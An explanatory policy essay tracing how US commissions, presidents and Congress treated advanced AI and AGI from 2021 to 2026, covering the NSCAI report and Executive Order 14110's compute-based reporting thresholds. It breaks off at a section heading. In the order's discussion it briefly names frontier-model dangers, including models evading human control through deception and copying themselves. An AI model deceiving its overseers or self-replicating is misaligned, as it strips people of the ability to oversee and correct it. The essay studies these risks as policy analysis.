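# How far the US government had come by 2026 in recognising the stakes of artificial general intelligence

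## What it would mean for a government to recognise the stakes of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In documents produced between 2021 and 2026, US commissions, presidents and Congress treated advanced AI at different times as a field of competition with China, a hazard, a military asset and an industry to promote. It is harder to establish whether any of them saw AGI as something that could settle the balance of power between states, because the term has no agreed meaning and a government can easily use strong language about technology without acting on it.

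### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ widely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored from 0 to 100 per cent on the kinds of cognitive test that people take. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, whose definition is listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), require a system to outperform the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with levels, from "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks) up to "Superhuman". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that, under performance-based definitions, whoever claims to have reached AGI also picks the tasks and can widen or narrow them afterwards. Readers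 therefore need to know which definition an official is using to understand a statement about AGI.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, which is roughly how *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the word. The two-word term "Super Intelligence", by contrast, applies to AI systems of any ability. It has been the government's official replacement for "artificial intelligence" since President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026.

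A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is relative, so an official can regulate frontier models without holding any view about AGI.

A decisive strategic asset is a capability that gives its holder an advantage rivals cannot offset, so that a state would insist on holding or controlling it. That is a much stronger claim than "important technology". Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give a rough formula for the gap between important and strategic:

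strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is economic or military usefulness. Externality is the share of the benefit or danger that firms and individual military services ignore in their own decisions, and that the state therefore has to address. Nationalisation is how far those effects are rivalrous between countries; basic medical research scores low because its benefits spread easily to everyone. The three factors are multiplied, so a very useful thing can still score near zero if another factor is low. Armies need machine guns, for example, but presidents don't have to worry about the supply because armies can buy them on an open market.

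Rayon was strategic by Ding and Dafoe's reckoning, but it was not decisive, because a country could not use it to subdue a rival. In November 1988 Avtex, the only producer of the rayon fibres needed for American missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing, and officials had to negotiate a deal to keep it open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order as framing AI as a "strategic asset", which leaves open whether AI is also decisive.

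Hendrycks and colleagues give a more useful account of what a decisive advantage would look like. They describe "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a rival's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would go further, upending the nuclear balance as well and leaving rivals subject to the holder's will. A strategic monopoly is plainly decisive, but subnuclear dominance is less clearly so, because a rival with working nuclear missiles could still offset much of the advantage.

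"Dual-use technology" is a much weaker claim. It means only that a technology has both civilian and military applications, as trucks do. A government that sees AI mainly as an "economic advantage" will lean towards selling it, while one that sees it as a decisive asset will want to keep it, or at least to choose who gets it. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the equipment that makes computer chips. US firms held around half the world market for it. Selling it widely keeps those firms ahead, but withholding it gives Washington leverage over China.

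Someone can think hard about AGI and conclude that it would not be decisive. Writing in 2020, Ding and Dafoe classed AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and expected that, if earlier cases are a guide, its effective spread would take decades and require many complementary inventions. The obvious reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could produce those inventions itself, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. But they also think rivals would sabotage any project that came close, by cyberattack or by strikes on data centres, which would stop anyone from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. An official who declines to call AGI decisive may have been persuaded by arguments like these.

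### Five tests

Five tests measure how much of the idea an official text contains. They assess what officials committed themselves to, not whether those officials were right.

1. Naming: a text passes if its authors refer to AGI or superintelligence, or describe a system of that ability in other words, and fails if they write only about AI or frontier models in general.
2. Nearness: a text passes if its authors expect AGI soon enough to plan for, and fails if they leave it as an undated possibility.
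3. Decisiveness: a text passes if its authors hold that whoever has AGI gains an advantage others cannot offset, and fails if they promise only "leadership" or competitiveness.
4. Control: a text passes if the state claims power to own, direct, withhold or halt the most capable systems, and fails if it only asks developers to cooperate.
5. Commitment: a text passes if money, staff and deadlines follow in proportion to the claim, and fails if the result is a recommendation or another study.

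A government can easily meet one of these tests without meeting the others. An advisory commission can put AGI at the top of its recommendations, but it has no resources of its own to commit. Trump's executive order of January 2025, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reprints in full, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" but never mentions AGI. A government might also claim control over a model purely because the model is dangerous, without expecting to gain anything from holding it.

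Commitment needs a separate test because officially labelling technologies as critical has a poor record of changing policy. From 1989 to 1992 the Pentagon published annual lists of twenty technologies critical to American weapons. A National Critical Technologies Panel, set up in 1990 to say what counted as critical, gave no criteria. Ding and Dafoe cite Caroline Wagner and Steven Popper's judgement that such reports had little formal effect on federal technology policy.

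### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1942

The US government has once before had to recognise the stakes of a technology that proved decisive, at least for a few years. On 11 October 1939 Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist, briefed President Franklin Roosevelt on a letter from Albert Einstein. Einstein warned that uranium research made "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable and said he believed Germany was supporting such research. Roosevelt hesitated over the money but agreed to act at breakfast the next morning. On 19 October he wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate (Roosevelt 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*). Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's history, attributes the decision to Roosevelt's belief that the country could not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon.

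Within about a week, the president had been told of the bomb and had a fair sense of how decisive it would be. The first funding, $6,000, came in February 1940.

The US government took some control of uranium research before anyone knew whether an atomic bomb was possible. In June 1940 Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee under the science administrator Vannevar Bush, who kept foreign-born scientists off it and blocked further publication on uranium. Most of the research still took place in university laboratories, funded largely by private foundations.

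The US government did not recognise that an atomic bomb might be near until the summer of 1941. In May a National Academy of Sciences committee said only that a bomb would not come before 1945, and in July a second committee promised no immediate applications. Days later Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, the British group studying the question. Its members estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Officials were persuaded by these specific estimates from people Bush trusted, after two years of warnings had failed to persuade them. By September James Conant, who now headed the research committee, was arguing that if anyone was going to make such a weapon "we must do it first" (Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014).

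Even then, the government committed in stages. "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," Gosling writes. In October 1941 Roosevelt allowed research but told Bush not to start production without his approval. On 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, he returned Bush's latest report with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* treats this as a tentative go-ahead. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August. On 1 December its commander, Leslie Groves, told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942.

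The whole process took a little over three years, and the war drove much of it. By early 1940, Roosevelt had grasped the danger but had spent only $6,000 on it. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues had already wrongly taken Roosevelt's delay in hearing Sachs as a sign that he was not serious. The parallel with AI is weakened by the fact that frontier developers are private firms with customers, whereas uranium bombs were not a commercial product. There is no particular reason to expect the stages to arrive in the same order.

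### Which official words bind

Statute ranks highest. Only Congress can appropriate money, and an act stays law until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

Executive orders come next. They tell agencies what to do, and their legal effect depends on the source of the president's authority (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). The government prints them in the Federal Register, its daily gazette, where President Joe Biden's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) filled 36 pages and Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) filled three. An order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office unless a successor revokes it, which often happens. Biden's order lasted from 30 October 2023 until 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. Trump's AI orders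 of 2025 are also "subject to the availability of appropriations". An order alone is therefore unlikely to pass the commitment test.

National security memoranda have the same legal force as executive orders. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) says that a directive's legal force depends on its substance, not its title, and cites a 1945 finding that a letter from Roosevelt had the force of law. Memoranda rank third here only because outsiders often cannot read them and so cannot hold anyone to them.

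A strategy document sets out intentions, which agencies act on because the president wants them to or because another instrument requires it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), for example, describes the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as "a policy agenda". Advisory commissions have no power to bind anyone, including Congress. The two that matter for AGI are the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the China commission), a bipartisan body that advises Congress.

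Speeches are the weakest form of recognition. The Justice Department's *Status of Presidential Memorandum on Use of the Polygraph* (2009) concluded that a memorandum from President Lyndon Johnson to department heads was not binding because he had never issued it as a directive, and a speech has even less claim to be binding.

This ranks statements by the force they carry, which is a poor guide to what the people writing them believe. Commissioners with no budget can write down what they think will happen, but lawyers drafting an order mostly cannot.

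Some of what officials believe is also secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) reports that many national security directives are classified and may stay so for years or decades after the administration that issued them. During the atomic bomb project, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (March 1942) told the president that questions of general policy were confined to five men, including Bush, and many of the project's workers first learned from radio reports about Hiroshima what they had been making. Anyone judging the government from public papers in December 1942 would have missed nearly all of the project. For AI, the likeliest gaps are intelligence estimates of when AGI will arrive, private arrangements with developers, and secret budgets. A public text that fails on nearness, control or commitment therefore shows only that public evidence is absent.

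### What US law means by AI

Congress defined artificial intelligence in a law enacted on 1 January 2021, now section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2022). The definition describes "a machine-based system" that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people define. Such a system uses machine and human inputs to perceive those environments, turns its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options for information or action.

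This definition sets no threshold of ability, generality or computing power. It covers a program that predicts which emails are junk as well as the best frontier model. An order that borrows the definition, as Trump's did in January 2025, covers AGI without singling it out. The phrase about human-defined objectives would also be an awkward fit for a superintelligence that chose its own objectives, a case the drafters probably did not have in mind. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the change of vocabulary in September 2026 left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being.

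### The documents

| Date | Document | Issued by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Final report | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Advisory commission |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* | President Biden | Executive order |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) | President Biden | National security memorandum |
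| November 2024 | Annual report to Congress | China commission | Advisory commission |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* | President Trump | Executive order |
| July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* | White House | Strategy document |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission order | President Trump | Executive order |
| December 2025 | National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 | Congress | Statute |
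| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* | President Trump | Executive order |
| 29 September 2026 | *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* | President Trump | Executive order |

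## AI as a field of national competition: the 2021 commission report

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The commission started work in spring 2019 and released its final report, of more than 750 pages, on 1 March 2021.

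According to NSCAI's *Preface*, Congress wanted recommendations to "advance the development" of AI for national security, so it assumed that the country needed more AI. The mandate was also broad enough for the commissioners to focus on AGI. The topics to examine included "the future evolution of AI", and one of the legal definitions that NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) reprints covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". But the commissioners wrote mostly about China and the slowness of their own government.

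### China, readiness and war

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China an "AI peer" in many areas and a leader in some applications. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* presents this as the first threat to American technological predominance since the Second World War, and warns that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends hold.

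The January 2021 draft gives the reasoning at more length. China had had a national plan since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, with timelines, money and favoured firms such as Huawei, Baidu and Tencent. The draft also argues that a lead could become permanent, because a company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts more users, until a few platforms dominate. If those platforms were Chinese, Beijing could harvest foreigners' data and put pressure on their governments. This argument about market share would apply to the AI of 2021 and doesn't depend on anyone building a system as capable as a person.

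The commissioners said the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, that meant shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understood software, faster purchasing, and new ideas about how to fight. According to NSCAI, the government lagged behind commercial practice even in basic business automation.

The commissioners argued that the US had to hurry because human operators could not defend against drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks that AI coordinated in seconds, so defenders would need AI too. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, provided that a human commander or operator authorised their use. They also wanted the US government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

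Not everyone accepted the premise of a race. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* highlights the Cold War comparisons, including one between AI and the arrival of long-range missiles. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. That suspicion is reasonable, since several commissioners came from companies that stood to gain. But the commissioners did not invent China's plan for 2030, which was public. The inference from "China wants to lead in AI" to "China is racing for AGI" is weaker. Transformer disputes it, and the commissioners mostly didn't make it.

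### The recommendations and their fate

Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and called it "a modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow, and compared the effort to the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956 (about $96 billion in 2021 money). The commissioners wanted funding for civilian AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026, which implies a base of about $1 billion in 2021.

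The commission wanted perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories. A single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips, and the commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. It proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, to run the whole strategy.

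Schmidt and Work called the shortage of talent the single greatest obstacle to buying, building and using AI for national security. The commission's proposed remedies included a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve of digital experts, and visa reforms to attract and keep skilled immigrants.

Congress had already adopted some of the commission's earlier proposals in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The fate of the larger ones was mixed:

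| Recommendation | What had happened by January 2025 |
|---|---|
| About $35 billion for chip manufacturing | Congress provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies | The Biden administration restricted China's access to both equipment and advanced chips in October 2022 |
| A fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending | The Pentagon's annual request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
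| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 | Funding remained far below this level |
| A technology council led by the vice president | President Biden did not create it |
| A Digital Service Academy | Congress did not create it |

Transformer is the source for the Pentagon figures and for the description of the commission's request as fivefold. The Pentagon's request a little more than doubled, well short of what the commissioners wanted.

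It is hard to say how much of this the commission caused. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces the October 2022 controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, a former commissioner. Those officials might well have pushed for controls without the report. The administration also restricted chips themselves, which went beyond the executive summary's call for coordinated controls on chipmaking machines. In its January draft, the commission had warned that cutting the technology ties that benefited American companies and basic research would be counterproductive.

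The US government made more progress on chips than on people or institutions, probably partly because a chip factory is a concrete project with a price and a location, and an export rule needs no new agency, whereas Congress would have to create a service academy from scratch. The shortage of people, which Schmidt and Work considered the most serious, largely remained.

### Where AGI appears

NSCAI's *The Final Report* discusses AGI in an introductory chapter on the state of the technology, as the last of five research frontiers. The earlier ones include teamwork between people and machines, and chips that let a phone run a model without sending its data elsewhere. AGI does not appear in the chair and vice chair's letter, the executive summary, or the short conclusions the report gives for each of its 16 chapters.

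NSCAI's published *Artificial Intelligence in Context* has a passage headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", which begins by observing that AI had so far shown only "narrow and deep competencies". The January draft has a full paragraph under the same heading. It uses "artificial general intelligence" once, as a term "some researchers" used for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow areas of expertise. This is looser than most definitions of AGI because it doesn't require AI to match a human standard. The commissioners noted a debate over whether general ability would come from specific breakthroughs or from steady progress on several skills at once, but did not take a side.

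The commission's draft states that breakthroughs "are decades away and in no way guaranteed". This was a common view in defence circles. CNA (2020), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, had also put true AGI "at best, decades off" and thought that it might never arrive. Still, the draft contained evidence that could have made the commissioners less sure. They called AI forecasting difficult, and a few paragraphs earlier they acknowledged that hardly anyone five years before had predicted systems able to write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose", citing the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3.

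The draft also contains the commission's clearest statement of what AGI would mean. It says that more general AI methods, if achieved, "would have an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security", and that the United States should therefore not "shy away" from studying them and working towards them. The published report added some caution, which was unusual for an official American document in 2021. It acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, meaning ways to make an AI system's goals match human values.

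The draft paragraph on AGI does not assign any agency to watch for a breakthrough, either in the United States or in China. The closest recommendations are in the executive summary, which calls for intelligence agencies to collect more scientific and technical information and for the government to keep identifying technologies "farther over the horizon". Officials could have used either recommendation to track AGI, but neither mentions it.

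### An early recognition of AGI, or a report about useful tools?

The strongest evidence for early recognition of AGI's stakes is the executive summary's statement that "advances in AI build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". Someone who expects AGI to speed up its own improvement would say much the same. The matching passage in the January draft made the weaker claim that the advantage would go to whoever first turned AI developments into applications.

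The commissioners' language about electricity hardened in the same way. The draft's introduction called AI "a very different kind of general purpose technology", but one at a similar juncture to electricity in 1901, when Thomas Edison called electricity "the field of fields". The executive summary in March said that AI "is not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". The commissioners still used the comparison, however, saying immediately afterwards that Edison's words about electricity captured the future of AI.

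The opening of the draft's chapter on the technology best supports the view that the commissioners saw AI as a collection of useful tools. It describes AI as "a constellation of technologies" and not as any one machine or program. The draft adds that many of the most important effects would come from putting existing algorithms to work, some of them more than ten years old, and that doing so is "a slog even after the science is settled". The commissioners' account of risk is consistent with this view, since it deals with the faults of unreliable equipment. The main technical worries in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* are that systems are brittle, open to attack and biased, and that people will trust them too much or too little.

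A detailed plan from NSCAI (2021) also proposed a National Technology Foundation with eight priority fields, including AI, biotechnology, quantum computing, 5G and energy. The think tank CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a response published the same day, praised the report for being "about more than AI". That breadth makes sense in a strategy for national competitiveness, but it would be odd if the commission had thought that one technology might settle the balance of power.

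The tools reading is more accurate, mainly because the commissioners believed AI would spread widely. Schmidt and Work wrote that AI "will not stay in the domain of superpowers" and described it as often open-source and spreading fast. A technology that criminals can download can't be a decisive strategic asset for one state. The way to compete with such a technology is to adopt it faster than rivals do, which is what most of the report recommends. The commissioners also wanted most AI progress to stay with companies and universities, supported by public money, and did not propose giving the state power over the most capable systems. The report passes only the first of the five tests, naming, and on nearness the January draft strongly suggests that AGI was not close.

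In a passage of the letter that doesn't fit this picture well, Schmidt and Work worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, because cutting-edge AI needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power. They therefore argued for sharing computing resources more widely. But if advanced AI depends on scarce chips, a government can instead try to deny them to a rival. According to Transformer, US officials came to think this way once they began to worry about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The commission had already helped to direct their attention to chips for other reasons.

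Schmidt's circle changed its mind within four years about when AGI might arrive. After the commission closed, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that continued its work. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), published that January, describes an "intense" competition with China over AGI and predicts the next level of AGI within the year, citing Morris and colleagues' scale of levels and a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The account of China had hardly changed: the rival was better organised, and the American lead might not last. But the competition was now over AGI, and by March 2025 Schmidt was publicly arguing against a state-run race to get it.

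## Frontier models as a hazard to be reported: the 2023 executive order

The 2021 commission described AGI as decades away. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about powerful models while still planning them. Biden's officials were worried about what the models themselves might do, whereas the commissioners' main concern had been falling behind China.

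### From ChatGPT to the order

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, but the laboratories carried on training. The letter also called for "tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability", which is close to what the order later required.

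The companies were asking for rules too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Biden in early May and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Two weeks later he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

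On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. They promised to "red-team" new models, which means attacking them to find flaws and dangerous abilities. These dangers included help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to guard the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that would let anyone who copied them run the model. The remaining commitments included watermarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and research on bias and privacy.

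The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could release a model as capable as GPT-4 without being bound by them, as CNAS (2023) pointed out. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own best model. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the promises a "bridge to government action" and mentions that an executive order was on its way.

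The companies' later record suggests that officials were right to want something firmer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories (Apple had joined in July 2024) had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The security scores are weaker evidence than they look, because companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements and had never promised to, and some of the 11, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mostly don't build frontier models. But nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were keeping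 their promise to secure model weights.

It is harder to say how much the warnings about extinction influenced Biden. According to *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), he had seen fake images of himself and his dog, was struck by voice cloning, and made labelling AI-made content a priority. He also thought the government had reacted too late to social media. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing him about harms that AI was already causing. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, recalled watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with him in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and said that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". The order covers all these concerns. Scientific American put its length at nearly 20,000 words, with provisions on visas, tenant screening and robocalls, but section 4.2, which deals with frontier models, is short.

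### What section 4.2 required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applies section 4.2 to a "dual-use foundation model". To meet the definition, a model had to:

- be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels);
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- be useful across a wide range of contexts; and
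- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, since a user might remove them. The order used "dual-use" in a stronger sense than usual, to mean that a generally useful model was also dangerous.

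Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden needed a power that he already had. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies and put government orders first. Biden used it only to demand information. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports on:

- any current or planned training of a dual-use foundation model, and the physical and digital security around it;
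- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers it found; and
- any large computing cluster, including its location and total power.

Companies that were building such models, or intended to, had to report on them continuously. Individuals and other organisations, as well as companies, had to report clusters.

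The order required companies to disclose their test results but did not require them to run any tests, so a developer that had tested nothing would apparently have had nothing to hand over. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, wrote guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order also set no minimum standard for protecting model weights.

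Biden used a different legal power, based on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks, to monitor foreign customers. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These rules, too, would require companies to report the sales but would not ban them.

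In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule to replace the first, temporary reporting arrangements. Companies would report every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* adds that the bureau expected the rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies", which would risk civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance.

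### The thresholds, with a worked example

Nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will turn out to be good at designing pathogens. The drafters therefore used computing power to decide who had to report until the commerce secretary set better conditions. The thresholds were:

- for a model, more than 10²⁶ operations in training (a hundred million billion billion additions, multiplications and the like);
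- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10²³ operations;
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in machines at a single data centre linked at over 100 gigabits per second.

A common rule of thumb gives the computing power that a language model needs for training:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

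Training a hypothetical language model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a little under half the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report it. Trained on 40 trillion tokens, the same model would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer would have had to report it. A model of this size would reach the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens.

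| Hypothetical model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Threshold | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 500 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | No |
| Same model, more data | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Yes |
| DNA model | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Yes |

The DNA model fits the definition poorly. Its 10 billion parameters fall short of the "tens of billions" specified, and a model that reads only DNA is hardly useful across a wide range of contexts. But the temporary thresholds applied to "any model" above them, so in practice the amount of computing mattered more than the definition.

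At full speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 11.6 days to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold for reporting a model. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent the training would take 29 days. Officials would therefore have known about any single site able to train a reportable model in about a month. They could have missed a developer who spread the work across several smaller data centres, although the developer would still have had to report the model.

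### Is computing power a good proxy for danger?

The obvious criticism is that training compute measures how much work went into a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and copy much of its ability with little compute, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. The threshold could also be too strict, since an enormous model that only forecast the weather would have crossed it. The drafters more or less conceded that the number of operations was not enough by itself when they set the biological threshold a thousand times lower.

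Altman told senators they could regulate by computing power, but that he would prefer thresholds based on capability. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities he had in mind, Altman was reluctant to say, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

The best defence of the compute threshold is that a capability threshold would have needed agreed tests, which barely existed in 2023. The July commitments describe such evaluations as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Tests also need a model that is at least partly trained, whereas a developer can work out the compute before training begins and an official can check it against the size of the cluster. And because the threshold only determined who had to file a report, including a harmless model by mistake would have meant only some paperwork for its developer.

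This reply is convincing for a first attempt at finding out who was building what. It gets weaker with time, because the threshold becomes less meaningful every year unless an official keeps revising it. Biden told the commerce secretary to update the conditions regularly and NIST to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The June 2026 order instead selects models through a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

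### What the order recognised, and what it left out

The order does not use the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". Its drafters almost certainly knew them, since Altman had testified that OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. They most likely saw no need for a contested word when they could list the dangers directly.

The order's drafters accepted that dangerous abilities could emerge in a general-purpose model simply because its developer had made it big enough, an idea the 2021 commissioners had barely considered. Otherwise it would have made little sense to require reports on every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, whatever its purpose. The drafters also took seriously the possibility that a model might deceive its overseers or copy itself, a worry that belongs much more to debates about AGI than to debates about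 unreliable software. But the order fails the naming test, though fairly narrowly, because a model could meet its definition while falling far short of people at most cognitive work.

The order fails more clearly on decisiveness. Officials who thought that frontier models would settle the balance of power would not have wanted to share their methods of control with rivals, yet Biden promised to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors". The order never mentions China. Section 4.6 asks the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download. A government that saw these models as decisive weapons would not usually consult the public on whether companies may give them away.

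CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reads the order as also trying to keep America's advantage in a "global race for AI leadership". This is partly right, since Biden wanted to attract foreign AI talent and said the United States should lead. But he wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and that it also includes building safeguards. The reports on weight security come closest to treating models as assets, because they imply that someone might want to steal the models.

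On control, the order's compulsory reporting went further than the July promises, but Biden claimed no power to own, direct, withhold or halt a model. He did not adopt the licensing that Altman had suggested, and the June 2026 order expressly rules out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing (Holland & Knight, 2026). The evidence on nearness and commitment is more mixed. Biden told the Energy Department to build tools for testing "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, so he was planning for somewhat better models. He gave agencies dozens of deadlines, but the order provided no funding of its own.

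### The institute, the revocation and what survived

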